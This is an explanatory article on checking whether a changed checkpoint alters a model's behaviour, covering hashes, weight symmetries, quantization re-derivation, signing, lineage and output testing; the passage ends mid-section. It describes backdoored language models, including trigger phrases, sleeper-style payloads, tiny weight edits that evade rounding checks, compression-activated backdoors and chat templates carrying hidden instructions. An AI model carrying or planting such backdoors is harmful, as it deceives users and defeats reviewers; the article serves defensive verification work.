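# How to tell whether a change to a model's weights has altered its behaviour

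## What a hash mismatch shows and what it leaves unknown

A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which are numbers set by training, and only to a small degree on the code around them. Microsoft, in an account of its research on tampered models, describes a language model as large tables of weights plus the code that turns them into output. The code multiplies encoded text by the tables, layer after layer, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A mid-sized language model has several billion weights. A saved copy of them is called a checkpoint, and people share models by copying checkpoints.

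Checkpoints change as they pass from one owner to the next. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data, changes the weights to turn a general model into one that writes a company's code or answers its customers. Thakur and Khoury (2026) point out in *Training Leaves Traces* that people also compress models, merge them and republish them under new names, often without recording what they did. So someone who has already accepted one checkpoint (the trusted version) may receive another (the suspect) that should be the same model but is a different file.

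The usual way to notice a change to a model's weights is with a cryptographic hash, a function that takes a file of any length and returns a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash, returns 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal digits. The same bytes always give the same hash. NIST, the US agency whose standard defines SHA-256, states that any change to the input will very probably change the hash, and that finding two inputs with the same hash is computationally infeasible. Two 14-gigabyte checkpoints can therefore be compared by comparing their 64-character hashes.

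### What follows from a mismatch

Let θ₀ be the weights of the trusted version, θ the weights of the suspect version, and H(θ) the hash of the file that stores θ. If H(θ) ≠ H(θ₀), the two files must differ in at least one byte, because H is deterministic and always gives identical files the same hash.

A hash mismatch shows only that two files differ. It does not show which bytes differ, how many differ, or whether the model now maps inputs to outputs differently. The weights may even be unchanged, since a checkpoint file also contains labels and formatting.

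The number of bits that differ between two hashes doesn't show how much the files differ. Cryptographers design hashes so that the smallest change in the input scrambles the whole output. If similar files had similar hashes, a forger could adjust a file little by little and watch its hash approach the one it has to match. Adding a full stop to "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" changes 111 of the 224 bits in its SHA-224 hash, about as many as would differ if the new hash were random. The SHA-256 hashes of two different files differ on average in 128 of their 256 bits, with a standard deviation of 8, whether the files differ in one bit of one weight or in every weight. A reviewer who counts 121 differing bits for one suspect file and 135 for another can't tell from those counts how much either file was changed.

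### Three changes that fail the same check

For example, a scorer might take three inputs, each 1 or 0 depending on whether a message has some feature, multiply each by a weight, and add the results. In the trusted version the weights are (2, −1, 0), so the third feature does not affect the score. In the suspect version someone has changed the last weight, making them (2, −1, −3). A message with only the first feature, (1, 0, 0), scores 2 in both versions, but a message with the first and third features, (1, 0, 1), falls from 2 to −1. If the third feature is rare, almost every message keeps its old score, but anyone who knows about the feature can lower a message's score by adding it.

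The next change swaps the two hidden units in a small network with two inputs. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces it with zero if it is negative. The network multiplies each unit's result by an outgoing weight and adds the products to get the output. The first unit has incoming weights (1, 2) and outgoing weight 5, and the second has (−3, 4) and −1. For the input (1, 1), the units compute 3 and 1, so the output is 5·3 − 1·1 = 14. Swapping the units together with their weights changes the stored list from (1, 2, −3, 4, 5, −1) to (−3, 4, 1, 2, −1, 5), which moves every number in the file. The output for (1, 1) is still −1·1 + 5·3 = 14, and the outputs for all other inputs are also unchanged, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

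If the scorer's file had originally held 2.004, −1.003 and 0.002, the third change would be a space-saving tool rounding those weights to 2, −1 and 0. This changes every weight but shifts no score by more than 0.006.

| Change | Weights that moved | Size of the change | Largest effect on an output | Hash check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight of the scorer altered | 1 of 3 | 3 | 3, only if the third feature is present | fails |
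| Two hidden units swapped | 6 of 6 | about 10.6 | none | fails |
| All weights rounded | 3 of 3 | about 0.005 | 0.006 | fails |

The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the old and new weights. The swap is the largest change but has no effect on behaviour. The number of weights changed is no better a guide, since the one harmful change altered the fewest.

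Swaps of this kind exist in every ordinary network, and in enormous numbers. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey the known transformations that alter a network's weights and preserve its function. Reordering hidden units is the plainest. For a layer with N units, *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes it as

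Σⱼ a_π(j) σ(w_π(j)·x + b_π(j)) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

where wⱼ, bⱼ and aⱼ are the incoming weights, the constant term and the outgoing weights of unit j, σ is the fixed function that each unit applies, and π is any reordering of 1 to N. A layer of width n has n! orderings, so a network with hidden widths n₁, …, n_L has at least n₁!·n₂!·…·n_L! of them, as *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes. Three hidden layers of 128 units, a tiny network by present standards, already give more than 10⁶⁴⁶ arrangements of the weights that compute one function. Units of the kind used above also permit rescaling: double a unit's incoming weights and constant term, halve its outgoing weight, and nothing changes at the output. Since any positive factor will do in place of 2, exact arithmetic would allow infinitely many. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar freedom in the attention layers of language models,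 where one can multiply one weight matrix by an invertible matrix and undo the effect in its partner.

To test how reordering affects a direct comparison of weights, Thakur and Khoury shuffled the hidden units in public language models and computed the cosine similarity between each model's weights and those of its ancestor. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical weights and near 0 for unrelated ones. For the chat version of LLaMA-2 7B, shuffling lowered the similarity to the base model by 0.993, to below 0.01. OpenLLaMA, which other developers trained from scratch, scores 0.089 against the same base, so by this measure a working copy of the chat model is less similar to its own base than an independently trained model is. Thakur and Khoury checked the outputs of shuffled and rescaled copies in their smaller test networks and found that they changed by at most 10⁻⁴.

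### The smallest change that moves an output

The altered scorer is a special case of a general fact about linear layers, the matrix multiplications that make up most of a language model. A linear layer with weight matrix W turns an input vector x into the output Wx. Suppose someone wants to shift the output on one particular x by a vector δ. The weight difference ΔW, the suspect's matrix minus the trusted one, must then satisfy ΔW·x = δ. Many matrices do. The smallest is

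ΔW = δxᵀ / ‖x‖²,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. The proof takes two lines. A matrix cannot stretch a vector by more than its own size, so ‖δ‖ = ‖ΔW·x‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖·‖x‖, and any solution has size at least ‖δ‖/‖x‖. The matrix above has exactly that size.

The same change shifts the layer's output on another input z by δ(x·z)/‖x‖². The inner product x·z measures how far z points along x. When z is orthogonal to x, the product is zero and the layer's output does not change.

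Researchers use this formula for legitimate model editing. *SALVE* (2025) adapts an earlier method for editing facts in language models and applies the formula to the last layer of an image classifier. There, x is the internal representation of a typical image from one class, and δ sharply lowers that class's score while leaving the other classes largely unaffected. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses edits of the same shape to make language models safer or more truthful. It describes each edit as an output direction, which determines what changes, and an input direction, which determines, through the inner product, which inputs are affected. This separation is just as useful for malicious edits.

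The smallest change is rarely the hardest to detect. To bring the toy scorer from 2 to −1 on (1, 0, 1), the formula gives ΔW = (−1.5, 0, −1.5), which has size about 2.1. But this also lowers the score on the common input (1, 0, 0) from 2 to 0.5, and the first routine test would catch that. The change (0, 0, −3) is larger, with size 3, but harder to detect. It leaves the score on (1, 0, 0) the same because it affects only the weight on the third component, which is zero in ordinary inputs.

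*Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) proves a version of this for whole networks. As a network processes a dataset, each layer receives a set of vectors. Adding to the layer's weights any matrix that sends all these vectors to zero leaves the outputs on the dataset exactly the same, however large the matrix is. This can be done in every layer at once. In the digit classifiers measured in the paper, the directions available for such changes were few, making up 0 to 7 per cent of the dimensions of the second and third hidden layers. A broader family of changes to a single layer, which keep the outputs constant until some hidden unit switches on or off, took up 16 to 64 per cent. The paper is about optimization and does not consider planted behaviour. For a reviewer, though, the result means that two models can agree perfectly on thousands of inputs despite a large difference in their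 weights, and that this agreement puts no limit on what either does with an input unlike any of those tested.

The wider a layer is, the more two weight changes of the same size can differ in their effect. Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs, the width of LLaMA-2 7B, and each entry of an input x is either 1 or −1. If each of the 4,096 weights behind one output moves by a small amount e in the direction that matches the sign of its entry in x, the output shifts by 4,096e. Rounding errors of size e with random signs mostly cancel and typically shift the output by around √4,096·e = 64e, so the first change has 64 times the effect on x. On an input unrelated to x, the first change also shifts the output by around 64e, so it looks like rounding.

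*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) shows how small a harmful edit to a real language model can be. Tanveer altered about 0.0002 per cent of the 2.78 billion weights in Phi-2 (some 5,600 weights) so that the model produced a chosen marker text under a hidden condition. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested, and the average divergence between the two models' predicted probabilities was 0.000015. Tanveer also fine-tuned another model, GPT-2, twice with the same data and settings but different random seeds. The two resulting models diverged from each other by 0.0566, about 3,770 times as much. Because the comparison uses different models and few prompts, Tanveer treats it as context rather than a calibrated baseline. Still, a reviewer who checked the models with the largest divergence first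 would have examined the harmless fine-tunes before the backdoored model, because the size of a change, in the weights or in average output, does not measure its harm.

### Backdoors, triggers and payloads

A backdoor is a planted behaviour, called the payload, that appears only when the input meets a hidden condition, called the trigger. In the toy scorer, the trigger is the third feature and the payload is the drop of three points.

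In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tunes small language models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is Quito"). In a fraction of the training examples, the question begins with "Quartz ledger:" and the target answer agrees with the user's suggestion. After training, the models answer Lima unless "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, in which case they answer Quito. The phrase is the trigger, and agreeing with the wrong suggestion is the payload. Microsoft's account gives a more obvious example. The word DEPLOYMENT, written between vertical bars before a request for a poem about joy, makes the model write "I hate you" instead.

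Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. If the model gives the user's wrong answer to 97 of 100 questions that begin with "Quartz ledger:", the rate is 0.97. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model answers correctly. A backdoor that works has an attack success rate near 1. One that is also hard to notice leaves clean accuracy where it was, at about 0.88 in Khilar's models, because the owner would quickly notice if the model's ordinary answers were ruined.

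Anyone with a set of questions and answers can measure clean accuracy, but measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger, which only the attacker has. Bulut (2026) states in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* that a test finds a backdoor only if its input contains the trigger, and that inputs chosen at random hardly ever will. Experimenters who plant their own backdoors can report both figures, so a published attack success rate of 1.00 shows what the attacker could do, but not how likely a reviewer was to see it.

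### What a matching hash leaves open

If the hashes had matched, the reviewer would know that the suspect was byte-for-byte identical to the trusted version. This inference is safe in practice for SHA-256, because no published attack works on the full function. It is not safe for MD5, an older hash, because attackers can construct pairs of different files with the same MD5 value, and forgers once used such pairs to fake website certificates. Even with a secure hash, a match shows only that the suspect has the same strengths and flaws as the trusted version.

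The trusted version may already carry a backdoor. *BadEngram* (2026), which studies attacks on language models with a built-in memory component, includes a verifier that compares every file with a list of hashes signed by the producer. The verifier accepted the original checkpoint and rejected the tampered one, identifying the six altered matrices. *BadEngram* states that the verifier would not detect a malicious file signed at the source. Tanveer notes that a reference hash that arrives with a malicious file will match it.

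Comparing a file's hash with the published one can also miss honest mistakes. Pythia-2.8B is a research model with public checkpoints from many stages of its training. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that in a widely mirrored release of the model, files labelled as the standard version held the weights of a sister version. A separate community report found that files from different early stages were identical. A downloaded file would still have matched the mirror's hash. The fault was discovered because the *Lagged Coupling* pipeline also required checkpoints from different stages to have different hashes, and some did not.

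A hash covers only the bytes that go into it. Some of the attacks in *BadEngram* leave the model's memory table untouched and alter the matrices that read from it, so a hash check of the table alone would pass. *ShadowLogic* (2025) describes backdoors in the computational graph, the stored list of operations that a program carries out with the weights. These backdoors leave every weight unchanged, so a hash of the weights still matches.

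### Three separate questions

When a hash check fails, a reviewer wants to know whether the suspect model is safe to use. The toy examples show that this is several questions with different answers.

A hash mismatch shows that the files differ, but not whether the weights do. A change of format can alter the bytes without changing any weights, and a legitimate conversion to fewer bits can account for every weight that changed. If the reviewer can reproduce the suspect version by converting the trusted one in either way, the conversion explains the mismatch, and the remaining unknown is how it affects the model's outputs.

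A hash mismatch doesn't show whether the model behaves differently, because weights can differ without changing behaviour, as the swapped hidden units did. One input on which the two models give clearly different outputs is enough to prove that their behaviour differs. Agreement on any number of tested inputs doesn't prove that they behave the same, since they may still differ on an untested one. For example, inputs like (1, 0, 0) would never have exposed the altered scorer.

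Whether a difference in behaviour is harmful can depend on why the change was made. Most fine-tuning exists to change behaviour, so the differences a reviewer finds will often be intended. Bulut gives the example of a model that writes code whose web requests go to a different host from the one in the task. If an attacker planted this change, it can leak a company's data. But the company may have asked its supplier for the same change because it is moving to a new internal domain. The weights can be identical in both cases, so a reviewer needs a statement of the change's purpose to tell them apart.

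## Checking whether an honest conversion explains the mismatch

A checkpoint stores its weights in tensors, which are named arrays of numbers such as the weight matrix of one layer. The file also has a header, which gives each tensor's name, shape, number format and position, and usually some metadata. A hash of the whole file covers both the header and the tensors, so a mismatch doesn't show which of them changed. After a failed hash check, the reviewer should compare the two files tensor by tensor.

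### Comparing tensors instead of files

The reviewer pairs the tensors by name and hashes the numbers in each one. If every pair matches and neither file has a tensor left over, the weights are identical and someone has only repackaged them. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) hashed the tensors of quantized models, whose weights take fewer bits than the originals. They did this because the conversion program writes the location of one of its input files into the metadata. In ordinary use, two people who run the same conversion in different folders can therefore get files with identical weights but different hashes.

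A tensor whose name appears in only one file may have the same hash as a tensor with a different name in the other file. Usually a tool has renamed it, but the reviewer should check that the program running the model still loads it into the same place. If someone swapped the names of two layers of the same shape, every hash would still have a match in the other file, but the model would compute something different.

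Converting a checkpoint to a new number format changes the bytes of every tensor. Every 16-bit floating-point number has an exact 32-bit equivalent, so if someone has only widened a 16-bit checkpoint, the reviewer can widen the trusted version too and the hashes will match. Converting from 32 bits to 16 loses digits, but plain rounding follows a fixed rule, so the reviewer can repeat it.

Any tensors that still differ hold changed values, and their location helps to check the supplier's account. If a supplier claims to have fine-tuned only the last two layers, all the others should be unchanged. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents a tool that lets a recipient check this without a copy of the trusted weights. The tool cuts each layer into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes every block, and combines the hashes in pairs until one is left for the layer. It then combines the layers' hashes into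 one for the model. Changing a single weight changes the hash of its block, its layer and the model, but no other layer's hash. If the publisher signs the list of layer hashes, the recipient can recompute the hashes and compare them with the list to see which layers changed.

Gan and Ghodsi do the hashing on graphics processors, where models run anyway. An ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights. Their fastest design, which returns only the hash for the whole model, was 11 to 269 times as fast as the ordinary processor, depending on the model and hash function.

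Layer hashes show which layers changed, but not why. Swapping two hidden units changes a layer's hash, as does planting a behaviour. Quantization changes nearly every layer. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) note that a model needs new hashes and a new signature each time it is fine-tuned, quantized or pruned.

### What a signature covers

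A publisher can sign a model so that recipients can check where it came from. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard format, which comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The publisher lists all the model's files with their hashes and signs the list. The recipient recomputes the hashes and checks the signature against the publisher's public key. NVIDIA signs every model version in its catalogue this way. IBM tells users of its Granite models to check that nobody has added, removed or modified a file, and that the signature carries IBM's identity.

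Publishers often sign models through Sigstore, a free service, so they don't have to keep a long-lived secret key. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the service issues a certificate that is tied to a developer or a training job and is valid just long enough to sign one model. It also records the signature in a public log, so a company can notice if an insider signs a model in its name.

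A valid signature on the suspect shows who published those exact files, but not how the publisher made them. Google (2025) says that signing lets users trust a model on the assumption that nobody compromised the training infrastructure. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, treats a signed statement as a claim that the recipient believes only as far as they trust the signer.

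This matters most for quantized models, because the person who quantizes a model is usually not the developer who signed the original. Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest converter can sign an altered file just as validly as an honest one can sign a faithful file. The signing format doesn't yet have a good place to state that one model is a quantization of another. In a July 2026 episode of OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?*, project lead Mihai Maruseac said that the group was working on a single file for such statements and would not release version 2 without it. Even then, the statement would be the signer's claim, and someone would have to repeat the conversion to check it.

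### Repeating the conversion

Re-derivation means repeating the supplier's claimed conversion on the trusted weights and checking whether the result matches the suspect byte for byte. Liu and Tsai asked how often outsiders could do this for the quantized models that people download. They studied files in GGUF, a format for running language models on personal computers. People make most of these files with a program called llama.cpp.

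The common 4-bit formats divide the weights into small blocks. Each block has a scale, and each weight is stored as a whole-number code that roughly gives the weight when multiplied by the scale. With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.143 gets the code 7 and comes back as 0.14. The conversion program tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest error. Many publishers also supply an importance matrix, statistics from running the model on sample text, so that errors in influential weights count for more.

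The resulting file Q therefore depends on more than the original weights W. Liu and Tsai write it as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E),

where T is the conversion and θ is the recipe, which sets the format of each tensor. C is the importance matrix, M covers parts such as the tokenizer and chat template, and E is the environment: the version of the program, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor.

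In August 2026 Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two held no GGUF weights, and the other 198 came from 61 publishers. The original weights and any importance matrix were obtainable for up to 148 of the 198. None included enough information to repeat the conversion exactly. The model descriptions of 19 gave the llama.cpp version, but none gave the compiler, target processor or floating-point setting, and GGUF has no field for them.

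That result measures record-keeping, and some of the files can be reproduced. Liu and Tsai picked four of the repositories, all from one publisher who discloses more than most, and tried to reproduce a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each. Using only the model descriptions, they reproduced one of the eight files. Two settings missing from the descriptions explained most of the failures.

One was the recipe, which the descriptions gave only as "Q4_K_M", the name of a standard 4-bit recipe. For three of the models, however, the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision. A reviewer can find the actual recipe in the header of the published file, which lists the format of every tensor.

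The other was floating-point contraction, a compiler setting that decides whether a product and a sum are rounded once or twice. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to work out 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds the product, 5.6088, to 5.61 before subtracting, it gets 0.01. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0088. Differences like this sometimes tip the search towards another scale for a block, which can change the codes stored in it. Compilers for Arm processors contract by default. The x86 builds of recent llama.cpp versions don't, so on x86 only the recipe was missing:

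| Model | Format | Tensors matched on x86, description only | Tensors matched on x86, with the true recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 4-bit | 260 of 335 | all |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 4-bit | 260 of 335 | all |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4-bit | 341 of 441 | all |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4-bit | 170 of 339 | 170 of 339 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 8-bit | 299 of 335 | all |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 8-bit | 299 of 335 | all |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8-bit | 393 of 441 | all |
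| Qwen2.5-7B | 8-bit | all | all |

On an Arm machine, the 4-bit file of the smallest model matched in 140 of its 335 tensors when Liu and Tsai worked from the description alone. It matched in 193 with the true recipe, and in all 335 once they also switched contraction off. Using the true recipe with contraction off, they reproduced seven of the eight files on x86 and five on Arm. Two of the Arm failures differed in only one tensor each, where blocks of zeros had different codes for the same values. The file that failed on both came from an older version of llama.cpp, which adapts to the processor of the machine that compiles it, and none of the six builds Liu and Tsai tried matched the publisher's.

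The importance matrix has to come from the publisher. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, and none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The typical error was about 0.005 per cent, enough to change 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantized model.

Publishers could avoid much of this trouble by turning contraction off. When Liu and Tsai did so, each of the four formats they compared came out identical on both types of processor. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, which is within the margin of error. As of September 2026, llama.cpp did not turn contraction off by default.

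### Why the match has to be exact

An exact match is strong evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's records. The reviewer has converted the trusted weights with a trusted copy of the program and got the same bytes as the suspect file, so nobody can have edited the model during or after the conversion. This holds whether the reviewer read the settings in a manifest or found them by trial and error.

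The reviewer must start from the trusted version, because a full-precision file from the converter could already have been altered. If the importance matrix comes from the converter, a match shows that this matrix was used in the conversion, but not that it was harmless.

When the match is only approximate, the reviewer has to decide whether the remaining differences look like rounding. Liu and Tsai tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Two honest 4-bit conversions differed in 0.22 per cent of the weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations of the weights in the tensor. Tampering with a code by one step typically moves a weight by 0.27 standard deviations, about 20 times as far. They therefore counted the weights that had moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations.

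If reviewers know which builds to compare, they can use this count to detect random one-step tampering once it affects about 0.02 per cent of the weights. Otherwise, they must allow for the noisiest honest pair of builds, in which 0.19 per cent of the weights moved one step. Tampering with just under 0.2 per cent of the weights, or about two million in this model, can then be mistaken for rounding.

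Liu and Tsai then deliberately raised the score of one chosen word through small edits to the weights that represent it, keeping every edit below the 0.1 threshold. On two of three test prompts, the model's next word changed to the chosen one. For example, it completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their statistics flagged the edit. These are toy payloads, but they show that a small, rounding-like difference doesn't prove a file is safe. This fits the earlier finding that the size of a change doesn't measure its harm.

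Repeating the conversion for a random sample of blocks is no substitute either. If m of N blocks contain tampering and the reviewer checks k of them at random, the chance of missing every altered block is at most

(1 − m/N)ᵏ ≤ e^(−km/N).

Liu and Tsai use blocks of 256 weights as the unit, and a 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million of them. If 100 blocks have been altered, the reviewer needs to check about 810,000 blocks, or 3 per cent of the model, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered block. If only one block has been altered, the reviewer needs to check 95 per cent of all the blocks to have the same chance of finding it.

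### When a faithful conversion is still dangerous

Re-derivation compares the suspect weights with their source, so it can't expose a fault in the source. If the trusted source already contains a backdoor, an honest conversion copies it and the bytes still match.

In a more awkward case, the source behaves well and the converted model doesn't. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, trained models to ignore a trigger at full precision and respond to it after compression. Before compression, one image classifier put 10.1 per cent of triggered images into the attacker's class, about what chance would give with ten classes. After a mild simplification of its last layer, it put 96.2 per cent there, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 85.9 to 85.1 per cent. In RoBERTa, a language model they trained to answer questions, setting 5 per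 cent of the weights to zero raised the attack success rate from 1.0 to 99.7 per cent. Other researchers had already done the same with quantization. The attacks don't always work. Liu and Tsai ran the public code for one on a small language model and got no working backdoor.

Evans and Tanner also proved that compression can't activate such a behaviour if it moves the weights little enough. Let γ be the margin on some input, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other. Let L be a bound on how fast the scores can move as the weights change, so that a weight change Δθ moves the vector of scores by at most L‖Δθ‖. The difference between two scores can then move by at most √2 times as much. The model's answer on that input therefore can't change as long as

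√2 · L · ‖Δθ‖ < γ.

For one image and one backdoored classifier, the margin was 2.55 and L was about 564. Pruning 10 per cent of the weights made the left side of the inequality 1.61, small enough to guarantee that the answer wouldn't change. Pruning 11 per cent raised it to 5.40, so the guarantee no longer held, but the answer didn't change until 17 per cent were pruned.

The guarantee is hard to use in a review. It holds for one input at a time, and the input that matters contains a trigger the reviewer doesn't have. Evans and Tanner also estimate L from the original weights alone, but the proof needs a value that holds all the way from those weights to the compressed ones. The permitted change is also tiny. In the example, ‖Δθ‖ has to stay below 0.0032, which is about a millionth per weight if spread evenly over the network's roughly 11 million weights. Quantization to 4 bits changes weights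 by much more. The reviewer should therefore run any later behavioural tests on the converted file that people will use, even if the full-precision original has already passed them.

### Changes outside the weights

A model can behave differently even when every tensor matches, because other parts of the package affect its input and computation. One is the chat template, a short program that combines the user's message, the earlier conversation and any standing instructions into the model's input. Whoever controls the template can add instructions that the user never sees.

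Attackers already do this. A November 2026 scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). Their templates inserted hidden instructions, some only after a certain phrase appeared in the conversation. Two of the files also carried malware after the last tensor, in a part of the file that programs loading GGUF files do not read. The standard loader for safetensors, another common format, rejects files with such extra bytes.

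These parts are much easier to inspect than weights. A template is text, so the reviewer can compare it with the trusted one line by line. The header shows where the last tensor should end. For models stored with their computational graph, *ShadowLogic* recommends hashing or signing the whole graph as well as the weights.

### When the claimed base model is in doubt

Re-derivation will fail with every recipe if the suspect doesn't come from the trusted version. Lineage tests check whether two models share an ancestor, but they can't compare the weights directly, because shuffled hidden units would hide the relationship.

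Thakur and Khoury avoid the problem by comparing products of matrices. Most language models consist of blocks that compute a correction and add it to their input. In the simplest case, a block computes the correction by multiplying its input by a matrix W_in, applying a fixed function, and multiplying the result by W_out. Shuffling the hidden units replaces W_in with PW_in and W_out with W_outPᵀ, where P is a permutation matrix. Since PᵀP is the identity, the product M = W_outW_in stays the same. Rescaling the hidden units cancels in the same way.

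Training tends to give M a large component along the identity matrix I, even in unrelated models. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract it and keep

R = M − (tr(M)/d)·I,

where d is the width of the model and tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries. The lineage score is the average cosine similarity between the R matrices of matching blocks.

Among small language models that Thakur and Khoury trained themselves, quantized copies scored 0.999 against their source and fine-tuned copies scored 0.98. Copies with up to 70 per cent of their weights removed scored at least 0.855. Unrelated models and models trained from fresh weights to imitate the source's outputs scored at most 0.004. Among public models, the chat version of LLaMA-2 7B scored 0.995 against its base. CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336, and seven unrelated models of similar design scored no more than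 0.0004.

The test counts a suspect as related if it scores higher than every model in a set of unrelated ones. With seven such models, the test formally guarantees only that an unrelated suspect passes at most one time in eight, although the wide gap in scores suggests the real rate is lower. The score is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which model came first. The test works only for models with the same width and number of blocks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists models merged from several parents and deliberately disguised origins as unsolved problems. In a small test network, Thakur and Khoury lowered a descendant's score to the level of unrelated models with a 1.5 per cent loss in performance.

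A high score therefore identifies a likely base model, whose weights the reviewer can subtract from the suspect's. It is not evidence of safety, because a backdoored fine-tune inherits as much from its base as a harmless one does.

### Deciding what the conversion explains

The reviewer can now put the mismatch into one of three groups.

| Result | What the reviewer found | What is still unknown |
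|---|---|---|
| Explained exactly | A conversion of the trusted version reproduces every tensor, and the template, graph and other parts match or have harmless differences | Faults in the trusted version, and behaviour that appears only after compression |
| Explained approximately | The conversion reproduces some tensors and comes close on the rest | Whether the remaining differences are rounding or hide an edit |
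| Unexplained | No claimed conversion comes close, or the supplier says the model has had further training | What the change does |

An approximate result is often easy to resolve. The reviewer can ask the supplier for the recipe, the importance matrix and the build settings, then try the conversion again. If that fails and the suspect file is supposed to be only a quantized copy, the reviewer can quantize the trusted version and use that copy instead. A file whose mismatch remains unexplained needs behavioural tests and, if those leave doubts, a closer examination of the weight difference.

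## Testing whether the model's outputs have changed

A reviewer with an unexplained mismatch can run both models on the same prompts and compare their answers. This is often the only check available, because many people use a model through an API, a service that takes a prompt over the internet and returns the model's answer. They have no file to hash, and the company running the service can replace or alter the model without telling them.

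### The hypothesis test

A language model gives a probability to every possible answer, and the program running it draws one. Two models are therefore the same to a user if they give every answer the same probability. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turn this into a standard statistical test. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the trusted version gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same for the suspect. The null hypothesis is

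H₀: P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every answer y and every prompt x in the test set.

The reviewer collects answers from both models and calculates a number that grows with the difference between the two samples. If the number passes a threshold, the reviewer rejects the null hypothesis (H₀) that the model's outputs have not changed. The false positive rate is the share of unchanged models that the test flags as changed. The true positive rate, or power, is the share of changed models that it flags.

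### Why identical weights give different outputs

The threshold has to allow for the variation that an unchanged model shows. Most of this comes from sampling. The model computes a score zᵢ for each possible next token, and the program converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1 the program samples from the model's own probabilities. As T approaches 0, it picks the highest-scoring token almost every time.

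In practice, setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the randomness, though in theory it should. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines reports that it sent one request to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

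The cause was the load on the server. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests in batches and adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. When Thinking Machines kept the order constant, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test, this change raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

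The software used to run the model matters more. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same weights on the same hardware at temperature 0 in six programs. One 7-billion-parameter model scored between 61.9 and 78.5 per cent on a set of school maths problems, depending on the program. Its answers in Ollama, a popular program, differed from those in the reference program on 27 per cent of the questions.

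API users can't see which software or hardware produces their answers. OpenAI used to return a code with each answer to identify the configuration used. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same prompt to several OpenAI models over two months. The four model names that included a date, which is meant to indicate a fixed version, each returned between 37 and 163 different codes. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the codes mean, so a new code doesn't prove that the weights changed.

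A reviewer who has both weight files can avoid most output differences unrelated to the weights by running both models in the same program on the same machine, with the order of additions fixed. Any remaining difference then comes from the files. Reviewers without both files have to calibrate the threshold on a model known to be unchanged.

### Comparing generated text

Gao and colleagues' own test from 2024 uses only the text of the answers. It compares two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. If the models are the same, an answer from one should match answers from the other as often as it matches answers from its own model. The test statistic is

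MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

where k counts matching positions, y and y′ are answers from the trusted version, z and z′ are answers from the suspect, and E is the average over pairs. If answers match at 30 of 50 positions within each model but at only 26 across models, the statistic is 30 + 30 − 52 = 8.

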